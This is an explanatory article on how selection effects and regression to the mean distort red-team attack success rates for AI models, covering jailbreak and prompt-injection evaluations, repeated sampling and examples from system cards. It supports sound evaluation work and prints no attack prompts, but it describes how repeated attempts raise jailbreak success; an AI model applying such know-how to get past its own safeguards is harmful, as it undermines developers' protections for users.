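# Selection effects and regression to the mean in red-teaming success estimates

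## Attack success rates and the role of chance

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. A red team sends the system prompts written to draw out something the developer wants it to refuse, and counts how often they work. The resulting attack success rate (ASR) is commonly used to compare models, attacks and defences, but it depends partly on chance. The same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a team that selects the prompts that worked the first time will include some that worked by luck. The selected prompts therefore tend to succeed less often when tested again, an effect called regression to the mean.

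Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model, once each. The model complies with 200 and refuses 800. The team adds a new attack to each of the 800 refused requests, sends them again and gets 240 successes. It reports that the attack raised the success rate from 0% to 30%. But the team never sent the 800 requests a second time without the attack, so it doesn't know how many would have succeeded anyway. The rate could be close to zero. It could also be about 20%, in which case the attack accounts for only a third of the reported gain.

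The target is the model or system under attack. The judge is the person, simple rule or other AI model that determines whether a response counts as a successful attack. The intervention is whatever changes between the two measurements. In this example it is a new attack, but in other studies it can be a defence or a newer version of the target. The selection run is the first run in the example, which the team used to choose which prompts to keep.

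### Why a prompt can fail once and succeed the next time

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely candidate. A different draw early in the response can lead to an answer instead of a refusal. In its technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise notes that an agent may produce different results when given exactly the same task twice.

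Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling but not all of the variation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful requests to small open models five times each at temperature zero, and one model returned five identical texts for only 17.6% of the requests. The likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can differ slightly from one batch to the next. The judge still gave most of the differing texts the same verdict, but it also occasionally gave different labels to identical responses.

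The system itself can also change, because companies keep updating models that are already on sale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its comparison figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ from the figures at launch. Small choices in the test set-up matter too. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran one well-known attack against one open model while varying details such as the numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a careful researcher might plausibly choose, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. These differences aren't due to chance, but if such a change happens between two measurements, it will look like an effect of the intervention.

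The per-prompt success probability, *p*, is the long-run share of identical attempts with one prompt that succeed against one target under fixed settings. The fixed settings must include the target's version, the temperature, the system message and the judge, because changing any of them may change *p*.

A single run shows only whether a prompt succeeded or failed that time, not its success probability *p*. A prompt with *p* = 0.1 fails in nine runs out of ten on average, but even one with *p* = 0.9 sometimes fails, so one failure doesn't show that the model reliably refuses the prompt. Even 100 runs of the first prompt would estimate its *p* only to within about six percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. Most red-team studies run each prompt far fewer than 100 times.

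Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that *p* depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat under study and the sampling plan. Changing any of the last four changes *p* even if the model stays the same, so harm rates should not be attributed to the model alone, as they usually are.

### What an attack success rate estimates

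A new attack might succeed on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of patients on standard care. The two figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about patients who were never in it. For that purpose, the figures are estimates of two survival rates in a wider population. Those rates are the estimands, the quantities the study is meant to estimate.

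The distinction matters because some errors do not shrink as a study grows. If the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, the comparison would have been invalid even with a million patients. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of ASRs often make an equivalent error.

They build the estimand for a red-team study from three parts. One is a distribution of attack goals, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the study is about, from which the team's list is a sample. Another is the conditions of attack: what the attacker knows, what access and resources the attacker has, how the target is configured. The last is the success criteria, which say what kind of response would truly count as harmful. The judge is a working substitute for those criteria, often a poor one. For a single attempt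 at each goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from 𝒟,

where 𝒟 is the distribution of goals, *P* a request drawn from it, *L*(*P*) the target's response, and *s* a perfect judge that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. If the judge in use were perfect, α would simply be the average of *p* over all the requests in 𝒟. The ASR is an estimate of it from one list of requests.

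In the opening example, the 30% figure estimates how often the new attack succeeds in one attempt on requests that this model has refused once before. The 0% figure doesn't estimate anything, because the selection rule would have produced it from any list of requests, including one on which the model complies nine times out of ten.

Test prompts are commonly chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI builds one of its regular test sets around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it cautions that error rates on the set do not represent ordinary use. In the same document, OpenAI also estimated a rate for ordinary use by taking a roughly representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model rewrite the final reply. It estimated that about 8.6 turns per 100,000 would have broken its harassment policy. Both exercises concern the same model and developer,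 but their goal distributions differ, so neither result can substitute for the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of attack prompts tied even more closely to past failures, because attacker models wrote them under instructions to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models score worse on this set than the new one does, which OpenAI says is expected.

An attack success rate usually measures the share of goals the attacker reached, regardless of how many attacks each took. Kaur gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were bad. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad. The overall share of bad responses,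 which is closer to what a user would encounter, therefore can't be calculated from the published numbers.

### One attempt and many attempts

If a prompt has success probability *p*, and an attacker makes *K* independent attempts with it, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A prompt that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of working at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in fifty. These rates differ only because the definition of success differs, since the target and the prompt are the same.

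Both measures are legitimate. One-shot success (*K* = 1) suits a developer who wants to know what share of a given kind of request will end badly. Success in at least one of *K* attempts suits a threat from an attacker who can easily keep trying. OpenAI reports both sorts of figure for GPT-6 Astra. In tests of malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, OpenAI gives an average per query, and the model's resistance rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In tests of long conversations with an adaptive attacker, the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. The choice of measure greatly affects how safe a system appears. If every query had the same chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the lower resistance rate and 19% of the time at the higher one.

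Comparing a success rate based on one attempt per request with one based on many can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study sampled one response per request for the rival but 392 for its own method (eight at each of 49 sampling settings), and a scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. If a request had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 392 attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but the two percentages don't show whether it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the rival 392 attempts, using the intermediate prompts it generates along the way.

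Chouldechova and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition alone. In an earlier evaluation, 160 unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model, had produced a one-shot ASR of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no attack added, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier evaluation had reached 88% with about 50 attempts per request. The two evaluations used different judges, so the 5-point difference means little. Still, repeating the unmodified requests achieved most of what had looked like the effect of a sophisticated attack.

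The result over many attempts depends on how *p* is spread across prompts as well as on its average. In the example of 1,000 requests, 200 succeeded in the selection run. This could happen if every request has *p* = 0.2, or if 200 always succeed and 800 never do. In either case, one attempt at each request gives a success rate of about 20%. With ten attempts at each, the share that succeed at least once is 89% in the first case and 20% in the second. The same unknown spread determines how many of the 800 refused requests would succeed if retried unchanged.

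Real targets lie somewhere between these extremes, and the spread of success probabilities across requests can change while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature of two Llama 2 models, one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but success in at least one of 49 attempts rose. Many requests had gone from practically zero probability of success to slightly above zero, while others had become less likely to succeed. In a separate test, CAISI staff attacked an AI agent with five malicious tasks, and average success rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25. If every scenario had a 57% chance of success per attempt, essentially all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so much of the 20% that still failed must have had probabilities close to zero.

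### Showing that a failure exists and estimating how often it happens

Much red teaming doesn't require any of these rates. A team may only want to show that a system can be made to do something harmful, or to discover a new kind of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues call such work an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. CAISI describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and attackers succeeded at least once. Such a finding holds regardless of how many prompts failed first or why the attacker chose the one that worked, as long as the success is genuine. Someone can check that by reading the response and reproducing it.

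Kaur uses numbers to contrast testing whether a model can produce a certain harmful output with testing how often it does. If the testing procedure gives a false alarm one time in twenty, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the output by 20, whereas a clean result hardly changes those odds if the harm is rare. For frequency, suppose the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A test of 520 prompts should produce about five harmful responses at the higher rate. If it produces just one, that result favors the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven.

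Selecting prompts by their past results can bias estimates of how often an attack succeeds, but it doesn't affect whether a particular success is real. If one of the team's 240 successes contains working instructions for something dangerous, the developer has a problem to fix, regardless of the prompt's history. The claim that the new attack raised the success rate by 30 points is less secure, because the team's choice of prompts determined the starting rate.

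## Why selected prompts change with no intervention

When a team retests only the prompts that a model refused, some will succeed even if nothing has changed. How many succeed depends on the average success probability across the full set of prompts and on how much the probability varies from prompt to prompt. This effect is an example of regression to the mean, an idea that goes back to nineteenth-century studies of seeds and human height.

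### Galton's measurements of height

Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to put men and women on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. Children differed from the population's central height of 68¼ inches in the same direction as their mid-parent, but on average only two-thirds as far. For example, couples with a mid-parent height three inches above the center had children who were on average about two inches above it.

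The regression Galton found in heights also ran from sons to parents. Tall men had parents who were, on average, shorter than they were, and the mid-parents deviated from average height only one-third as much as their sons. (The fraction is smaller in this direction because an average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height.) Galton gave two explanations for regression. The better one is that people of ordinary height are so numerous that an exceptionally tall man is more often the unusually tall son of ordinary parents than a typical son of exceptionally tall parents. The other is that children also inherit from remote ancestors, who are of ordinary height on average and so dilute whatever is unusual about the parents. Dilution can't be the general explanation, because parents don't inherit height from their children.

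Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, describes regression to the mean as a statistical phenomenon rather than a genetic one, and demonstrates it with simulated blood pressures. The simulation measures 1,000 people twice, with no treatment in between, and the average is close to 90 mmHg both times. At the first measurement, 285 people have high blood pressure, defined as 95 mmHg or more. Their average is more than 2 mmHg lower at the second measurement. Other people have moved from normal to high, but a clinic that calls back only the patients with high first readings does not see them.

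The effect can be large in real data. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, tracked the medical costs of chronically ill health plan members over two years in which the plan ran no program for their conditions. Depending on the disease, the most expensive fifth of patients cost about $20,000 to $27,000 each in the first year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The least expensive fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. If the plan had enrolled the most expensive patients in a cost-cutting program after the first year, the program would have looked very successful.

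How far a selected group moves depends on the correlation between the two measurements. If the measurements follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, the group's average moves a fraction 1 − ρ of the way back to the overall average. In Linden's simulation, the most expensive fifth of patients started about $1,890 above average. Their average cost fell by $1,417 when the correlation was 0.25 and by $472 when it was 0.75.

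### The calculation for successes and failures

A red-team result is usually either a success or a failure. *A method for quantifying the regression to the mean effect* (Wilson, 2016) gives the simplest case of regression to the mean with two possible outcomes. If you toss 1,000 fair coins and then toss only the ones that landed heads again, the share of heads among them falls from 100% to about 50%, though no coin has changed.

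Prompts differ in their chance of success, unlike coins, which all have the same chance of landing heads. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) works out this more general case for medical diagnosis, where each patient has some probability of a positive result each time a doctor assesses them. The same mathematics applies to prompts.

Let the per-prompt success probability *p* vary across prompts with mean μ and variance *V* (the average squared distance from the mean). The repeat correlation is

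ρ = *V* / (μ(1 − μ)).

The denominator of ρ is the total variance of single results, scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The numerator is the part of that variance from lasting differences between prompts, and the rest is luck. If the luck in one run is unrelated to the luck in the next, ρ is also the ordinary correlation between two runs of the same prompts. Kraemer calls it kappa, a statistic that researchers often use to measure agreement between two raters.

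A prompt succeeds twice in a row with probability *p*². Averaged over all prompts, this is μ² + *V*, by the definition of variance. A prompt fails and then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. The average of that is

μ − (μ² + *V*) = μ(1 − μ) − *V* = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ),

where the last step replaces *V* with ρμ(1 − μ). Since a share 1 − μ of all prompts fail in the first run, dividing by 1 − μ gives their success rate in the second:

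success rate after one failure = μ(1 − ρ).

A share μ of prompts succeed in the first run, so dividing μ² + *V* by μ gives the rate at which they succeed again:

success rate after one success = μ + ρ(1 − μ).

Both results have the same form as the rule for bell-curve measurements. The failures start at 0%, which is μ below the average, and rise by a fraction 1 − ρ of that distance, while the successes start at 100% and fall by the same fraction of their distance above the average. The two groups therefore end up ρ apart. As Kraemer points out, the shape of the distribution of *p* doesn't matter, so two sets of prompts with the same μ and ρ will show the same average change.

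### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts whose success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, *a* and *b*, set its shape. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and Kraemer gives its repeat correlation as 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, the mean μ is 0.25 and the repeat correlation ρ is 1/3. About 280 of the prompts then have a success probability below 5%, about 180 have one above 50%, and only about 14 have one above 90%.

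The team runs every prompt once, then runs them all again without changing anything. On average, the results are as follows.

| Result in the first run | Prompts | Successes in the second run | Success rate, first run | Success rate, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 750 | 125 | 0% | 16.7% |
| Success | 250 | 125 | 100% | 50% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 25% |

The overall rate doesn't change, because 125 prompts go from failure to success and 125 go the other way. A team that retests only its failures, or only its successes, sees just one of these changes. In practice, the number of failures that turn into successes will usually fall between about 105 and 145.

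Few successes repeat because half of the 250 successful prompts have a hidden success probability below 50%. Weak prompts are so common that their occasional lucky successes make up a large part of the total, just as most very tall sons have parents of ordinary height. About 57 of the 750 failures also come from bad luck, on prompts that usually work.

*The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), measures ASR as the share of prompts that succeed. It warns that this share can drop sharply when a prompt must succeed ten times instead of once, because the stricter standard removes prompts that had passed by chance. In the example above, 250 prompts succeed once, but only about 16 would succeed ten times in a row.

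### The artifact share

In a before-and-after study of selected prompts, the total change is the sum of regression to the mean and the effect of the intervention. Khan, Olivier and Dunsmuir separate the two in *Quantification and Estimation of Regression to The Mean for Bivariate Distributions* and derive formulas for both that hold for any pair of related measurements. *Quantifying and Estimating Regression to the Mean Effect for Bivariate Beta-Binomial Distribution* (2024) makes the same split for counts of successes when the success probability varies from subject to subject, as it does in the example.

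The artifact share is the part of the change that would have appeared without the intervention, divided by the whole change. Suppose the team adds a new attack to the 750 prompts that failed, and 30% now succeed. The reported gain is 30 points. But 16.7% would have succeeded without the attack, so the true effect is 13.3 points and the artifact share is 16.7/30, or 56%.

Now suppose the team instead tests a defence on the 250 prompts that succeeded, and the success rate falls to 30%. The reported reduction is 70 points, but the rate would have fallen to 50% with no defence. The true effect is therefore 20 points, and the artifact share is 50/70, or 71%. The defence appears to have a much larger effect than the attack, mostly because successful prompts start 75 points from the average success rate of 25%, while failed prompts start only 25 points from it.

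The artifact's share of the gain also shrinks as the intervention gets stronger, so selection matters most for studies that report modest improvements. If the attack had raised the success rate of the failed prompts to 90%, the same 16.7 points would have made up only 19% of the gain.

Medical researchers have estimated similar shares in real studies. Hughes, Haley and colleagues (2015), in *Regression to the Mean and Changes in Risk Behavior Following Study Enrollment*, examined US women recruited because they were at risk of HIV. The share reporting unprotected sex in the past six months fell from 96% at the start to 77% a year later. They found that regression to the mean could explain almost all of the decline, so the study's regular interviews about risk may need little credit for it. This is close to the red-team case because the outcome was yes-or-no and recent unprotected sex was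 one of the conditions for joining.

Regression can also affect outcomes that were not directly used for selection. In the same group of women, Wilson looked at whether the most recent sexual act had been unprotected, which is closely related to the entry condition. Taking part in the study accounted for an estimated 69% of the decline in one model and 46% in another, and regression accounted for the rest. For worries about having enough food, which had little to do with the entry condition, taking part accounted for an estimated 95% of the decline. A red team that selects prompts with one judge and reports another judge's scores should therefore expect some regression in the second judge's scores, and more when the two judges agree more closely.

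Selecting people when their symptoms are at their worst can account for only a small part of their measured improvement. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed a study of alternative therapies for chronic illness that had no control group. Patients tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so Hamre and colleagues replaced the severity score at enrollment with an estimate of what it had been three months earlier. This reduced the improvement of 2.97 points on a ten-point scale by 0.43 points, or about 14%. Together with corrections for dropouts and natural recovery, it reduced the improvement by 37%. They meant the 37% as an upper limit on the effect of those biases, and they didn't correct for others, such as placebo effects.

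### How the artifact depends on the repeat correlation

In the next table, the average success rate stays at 25% and only the repeat correlation changes. The last two columns give the artifact share for the same two reported results: an attack that raises the success rate on previously failed prompts to 30%, and a defence that lowers the rate on previously successful prompts to 30%.

| Repeat correlation ρ | Failures that succeed next time | Successes that repeat | Artifact share, attack | Artifact share, defence |
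|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 83% | 107% |
| 1/3 | 16.7% | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 2/3 | 8.3% | 75% | 28% | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A share above 100% means the intervention made things worse. When ρ is zero, the successful prompts would have dropped to 25% without the defence, so a defence that leaves them at 30% has raised the success rate by 5 points. The team would still report a reduction of 70 points.

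The selection run alone doesn't show which row applies, since 250 successes from 1,000 prompts fit every value of ρ from 0 to 1 equally well. Wilson had this problem when trying to let the underlying probability vary from person to person. The model needed at least one more measurement before the intervention to separate that variation from an effect of the study. A second unchanged run of the whole set is enough to estimate ρ. In the example, 625 prompts would fail both times and 125 would succeed both times, so the two runs would agree on 75% of prompts. Two unrelated runs with the same success rate would agree on 62.5%. The excess of 12.5 points is one-third of the largest possible excess, 37.5 points, which gives ρ = 1/3.

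The repeat correlation can be low even when individual prompts behave predictably. Kraemer describes a medical test that gives the right answer 95% of the time for a condition that 5% of people have. The red-team equivalent would be 50 prompts that work 95% of the time and 950 that work 5% of the time. Each prompt gives its usual result 95% of the time, yet ρ is only 0.45. In one run, the 50 strong prompts produce about 47 successes, and the 950 weak ones produce about as many by luck, so only half of the successes would repeat. This matters for well-defended models, where successes are rare and weak prompts greatly outnumber strong ones.

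### Selecting prompts that failed several times

A team can reduce the artifact by keeping only prompts that failed in several runs. For the beta distribution, the effect is easy to calculate. A prompt with success probability *p* fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Weighting the original distribution by this factor produces another beta distribution, with *b* + *k* in place of *b*. The expected success rate on the next unchanged attempt is its mean:

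success rate after *k* straight failures = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *k*).

| Straight failures required | Prompts remaining | Expected success rate on the next attempt | Artifact share if an attack then reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 16.7% | 56% |
| 5 | 451 | 7.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 336 | 4.2% | 14% |

Even after ten straight refusals, about 14 of the remaining 336 prompts would succeed on the eleventh attempt. Raising the number of required failures from one to five removes nearly 10 points of artifact, but raising it from five to ten removes only 3 more.

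Repeated runs help because their average measures a prompt more reliably than one run does. Kraemer gives the standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* measurements, *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). With ρ = 1/3, the reliability is 5/7 for five runs and 5/6 for ten. Substituting these reliabilities for ρ in μ(1 − ρ) again gives 7.1% and 4.2%.

For prompts selected because they succeeded, the artifact starts three times as large and shrinks in the same proportion. Only about 41 of the 1,000 prompts would succeed five times in a row, and they would succeed 79% of the time on the next attempt. About 16 would succeed ten times in a row, and they would succeed 87.5% of the time on the next attempt, so a useless defence would still appear to block one in eight of them.

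The shape of the distribution of success rates matters when prompts are selected on more than one run. Suppose 500 prompts never work and the other 500 work half the time. The mean is again 0.25 and the repeat correlation again 1/3, so the expected success rate after one failure is the same 16.7%. After five failures, however, it is 1.5% instead of 7.1%, and after ten it is about 0.05%. Five or ten failures are enough to distinguish a prompt that works half the time from one that never works, but not one that works 3% of the time from one that never does. If a set contains many prompts that rarely work, some artifact will remain even after strict selection.

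### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that, once *p* is fixed, the result of one run doesn't affect the next. This fails if the software reuses the same random seed or returns a stored response to a repeated prompt. Suppose stored responses cover a random half of the prompts in the example. Only 8.3% of the failures would then succeed in the second run, and the repeat correlation would appear to be 2/3 instead of 1/3. But a new attack usually changes the text of the prompt, so the stored response no longer applies and the model generates a new one. Rerunning the unchanged prompts would therefore understate how much of the attack's apparent gain came from generating new responses. If an attacker revises a prompt after each refusal, later attempts may succeed more often than the formula predicts, but they are no longer repeats of the same prompt.

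If the target, its settings or the judge changes between runs, the second run's results combine regression with a real shift in the success probabilities. Suppose a new version of the model cuts every prompt's success probability by a fifth, so the overall success rate falls from 25% to 20%. A team that retests only the 750 prompts that failed earlier will still see their success rate rise from 0% to 13.3%, and may conclude that the new version is less safe. Retesting the whole set would reveal the mistake, because regression alone doesn't change the overall rate.

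The last assumption is that chance plays some part in each prompt's result. If ρ = 1, every prompt either always works or never does. A single run then classifies each prompt correctly, the prompts that failed keep a 0% success rate until something changes, and any measured gain is entirely real. This would happen if the model always returned the same response to a given prompt and the judge always gave that response the same verdict. Setting the temperature to zero brings a system closer to this condition but, as Larsen found, doesn't guarantee identical responses.

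Chance variation has the same effect on the arithmetic whether it comes from the model or the judge. A prompt may succeed on a second attempt because the model produced a harmful answer, or because the judge mistook nonsense for one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open how much each contributes to the extra successes that come from repeating a request. In that paper, repeating unchanged requests many times gave an apparent success rate of 100% under a check that looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when an AI model assessed the answers. Random errors by the judge lower the repeat correlation and add to the regression. An error the judge makes every time on the same prompt does neither, because it is a lasting part of that prompt's measured success probability, though it still makes the ASR wrong.

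None of this assumes that the intervention affects all prompts equally. An attack might, for instance, help most with prompts that almost never work and do little for the rest. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) attributes much of the confusion about such patterns in biological traits, such as heat tolerance, to studies that don't specify how the true values are supposed to change. Its own model lets the true change depend on the true starting value. Such a dependence is a real effect that would remain even if researchers could measure every prompt perfectly. It also means that the 13.3-point effect in the example, which applies to prompts that failed once, may not apply to the full set of 1,000.

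### Why a significance test doesn't help

When every prompt was selected because it failed, a change can appear statistically significant even with no intervention. The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which counts how many prompts changed in each direction and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if both directions were equally likely. But prompts that all failed in the selection run can change only to successes. In the example, 125 of the 750 failures become successes with no intervention, and the test gives a probability of less than one in 10^37, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of an effect.

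The test correctly detects that the success rate among these prompts differs between the two runs, but it doesn't show whether the intervention or the selection caused the difference. Collecting more data makes the misleading result more certain, but even a small study can produce one. Six changes in one direction and none in the other give a *P* value of 0.03, and a team would expect six changes from just 36 refused prompts without any intervention. A confidence interval has the same weakness. Around the 16.7% success rate, it would run from about 14% to 19%, a range that reflects the uncertainty from having only 750 prompts but doesn't account for how the team chose them. *Accounting for regression to the mean under the bivariate t-distribution* (2024) explains that when researchers select subjects for extreme first results, the paired t-test, the usual choice for numerical measurements,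 tests the sum of the regression and treatment effects.

Testing two attacks separately against the selection run can also make equally effective attacks appear to differ. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, describe a trial that randomly assigned people to an "anti-ageing" skin cream or to a version without the active ingredient. Wrinkles improved significantly from baseline with the cream (*P* = 0.013) but not with the other version (*P* = 0.11), and the researchers concluded that the cream worked. Comparing the two groups directly showed no significant difference. Bland and Altman then simulated 10,000 trials of two identical treatments in which both groups improved slightly. In 37% of them, one group showed a significant change and the other did not. With other sizes of improvement, the figure can reach 50%.

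The participants in those simulations had not been chosen for extreme results. Selection makes the error easier to commit, because both groups then improve even when neither treatment does anything. Suppose a team takes 60 of the refused prompts from the example, splits them at random into two groups of 30, and tries a different useless attack on each. Each attack has a 38% chance of a significant result against the selection run, so there is a 47% chance that exactly one appears to work. A direct test of one group's new results against the other's would give a false positive no more than about 5% of the time.

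## Ways of selecting prompts and what each does to the comparison

In the examples so far, the team tried attacks on prompts that had failed and defences on prompts that had succeeded. Regression to the mean moves the success rate in the direction the team hopes for, which inflates the reported effect. If the team instead tries an attack on prompts that had succeeded, or a defence on prompts that had failed, regression moves the rate the other way and can make a useful intervention look harmful.

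The table below uses the same 1,000 prompts as before, with an average success rate of 25% and a repeat correlation of 1/3. The attack halves every prompt's chance of failing, and the defence halves every prompt's chance of succeeding. All rates are shares of attempts, with one attempt per prompt.

| Prompts kept | Intervention | Reported change | Rate with no intervention | True effect | What the artifact does |
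|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed once | Attack | 0% to 58.3% | 16.7% | +41.7 points | Inflates the effect |
| Failed once | Defence | 0% to 8.3% | 16.7% | −8.3 points | Reverses its sign |
| Succeeded once | Defence | 100% to 25% | 50% | −25 points | Inflates the effect |
| Succeeded once | Attack | 100% to 75% | 50% | +25 points | Reverses its sign |

When prompts are selected by their result on a single run, the reversal doesn't depend on how good the intervention is, because a rate of 0% can't fall and a rate of 100% can't rise. This happens to developers when they retest a new version of a model only on prompts the old version refused, which is why the safer version in the earlier example looked less safe. It also happens to attackers when they refine a prompt that worked once and find that the improved version works less often.

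If the team selects prompts based on several runs, the artifact may hide an effect instead of reversing it. Suppose the team runs each prompt five times and keeps the 656 prompts that succeeded no more than once. Their success rate in those runs is 6.3%, but in new runs without the defence it would be 11.6%. With the same defence as before, it is 5.8%. The team reports a reduction of half a percentage point, when the defence reduced the rate by 5.8 points.

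### Selecting on another model's failures

Teams often collect prompts that broke one model and use them to test others. Luck in the first model's selection run has no effect on how the other models respond, so their scores don't regress. But the prompts still come from the first model's weak spots, which other models share to different degrees.

Suppose several models each comply with 25% of all the prompts, and a team keeps the prompts that succeeded once against model A. Let *c* be the correlation between model A's result and another model's result on the same prompt. The other model's success rate on the kept prompts is then μ + *c*(1 − μ). This is the earlier formula for a repeated success, with *c* in place of ρ.

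| Model tested on the kept prompts | Correlation with model A's result | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, selection run | | 100% |
| Model A, run again | 1/3 | 50% |
| A close relative of model A | 1/4 | 43.8% |
| A more distant model | 1/6 | 37.5% |

These models are equally safe on the full set. Running model A again removes the 50 points that came from luck, but model A still looks 12.5 points worse than the distant model. More runs won't close that gap, because these prompts really are harder for model A. The close relative and the distant model played no part in the selection, so comparing them with each other is fairer, but the close relative still looks 6 points worse than the distant model because it shares more of model A's errors. Models from one developer may well differ in how much they share model A's errors, since successive versions often share training data and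 methods.

User reports also select on failures, because users flag a response only after they notice an error in it. If a model makes a certain factual error in 30% of its answers to a question, the user who flags it saw one of those answers, and the same model would avoid the error 70% of the time if asked again. A set of flagged conversations therefore makes almost any later run look like an improvement on the original responses. The set also contains mostly errors that users can spot, so a model that makes subtler errors may score better without being more accurate.

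### Stopping early and discarding runs

Selection can also happen during the runs. Suppose a team reruns each refused prompt once, in case the refusal was a software fault, and counts a success on either run. In the example, this raises the success rate from 25% to 37.5%. If the team does this only when it tests its new attack, the attack gains 12.5 points over the baseline just from having a second try at each refused prompt.

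Stopping at the first success biases per-prompt estimates upward. If many prompts each work 10% of the time, and the team tries each one until it succeeds and records one divided by the number of attempts as its success rate, those estimates average about 26%. This is partly because about one prompt in ten succeeds on the first attempt and scores 100%. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives the correct 10%.

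A team can also stop the whole study once the result looks good. If it tests a useless attack against a proper control, checks for significance after each fifth of the data and stops at the first *P* value below 0.05, it will report an effect about 14% of the time instead of the 5% expected from a single test. The bias favours whatever result the team is waiting for, so a team that stops testing a defence after a run of failed attacks will overstate how well it works. Fixing the number of attempts in advance and logging every run, including abandoned ones, prevents most of this bias.

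### Three things that resemble regression to the mean

Prompts that failed once are harder than average, so regression and real difficulty usually occur together. In the example, 16.7 points of their 25-point shortfall come from bad luck, and the other 8.3 are a lasting difference. To separate the two, a team can rerun the whole set unchanged and use only the new results to compare the kept prompts with the full set, since any gap that remains is real difficulty.

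An intervention may also work better on some prompts than on others. Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern, because even a useless attack appears to add 16.7 points to the prompts that failed and take 50 points from those that succeeded. Telling the two apart takes three runs of the whole set: one to sort the prompts into groups, another without the intervention, and one with it. The team then compares the last two runs within each group. For the attack in the table, the gain is 41.7 points among earlier failures and 25 points among earlier successes. This difference in percentage points is real, but the attack halves the chance of failure in both groups. Researchers who report uneven effects therefore need to state which scale they used.

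The developer may also have trained the defence on the prompts used to test it. The improvement on those prompts is then real and will persist across reruns, so repeating the test won't expose the problem. The team needs to run both the old and the new model on new prompts from the same source that it kept out of training. If the improvement appears only on the training prompts, the model has learned little beyond those prompts.

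OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) discloses a similar case. It states that both of its prompt-injection tests are splits of the data OpenAI used for training, and so don't show how well the model handles new attacks. On one of them, which hides instructions in material from connected services such as email, resistance rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 99.8% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI later added attacks in much the same format, aimed at search and function calls, and GPT-5.4 resisted only 69.7% of those. The new attacks were stronger, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure the effect of training alone. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a cleaner design, in which half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data.

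### Why a correct result on selected prompts may not hold for all prompts

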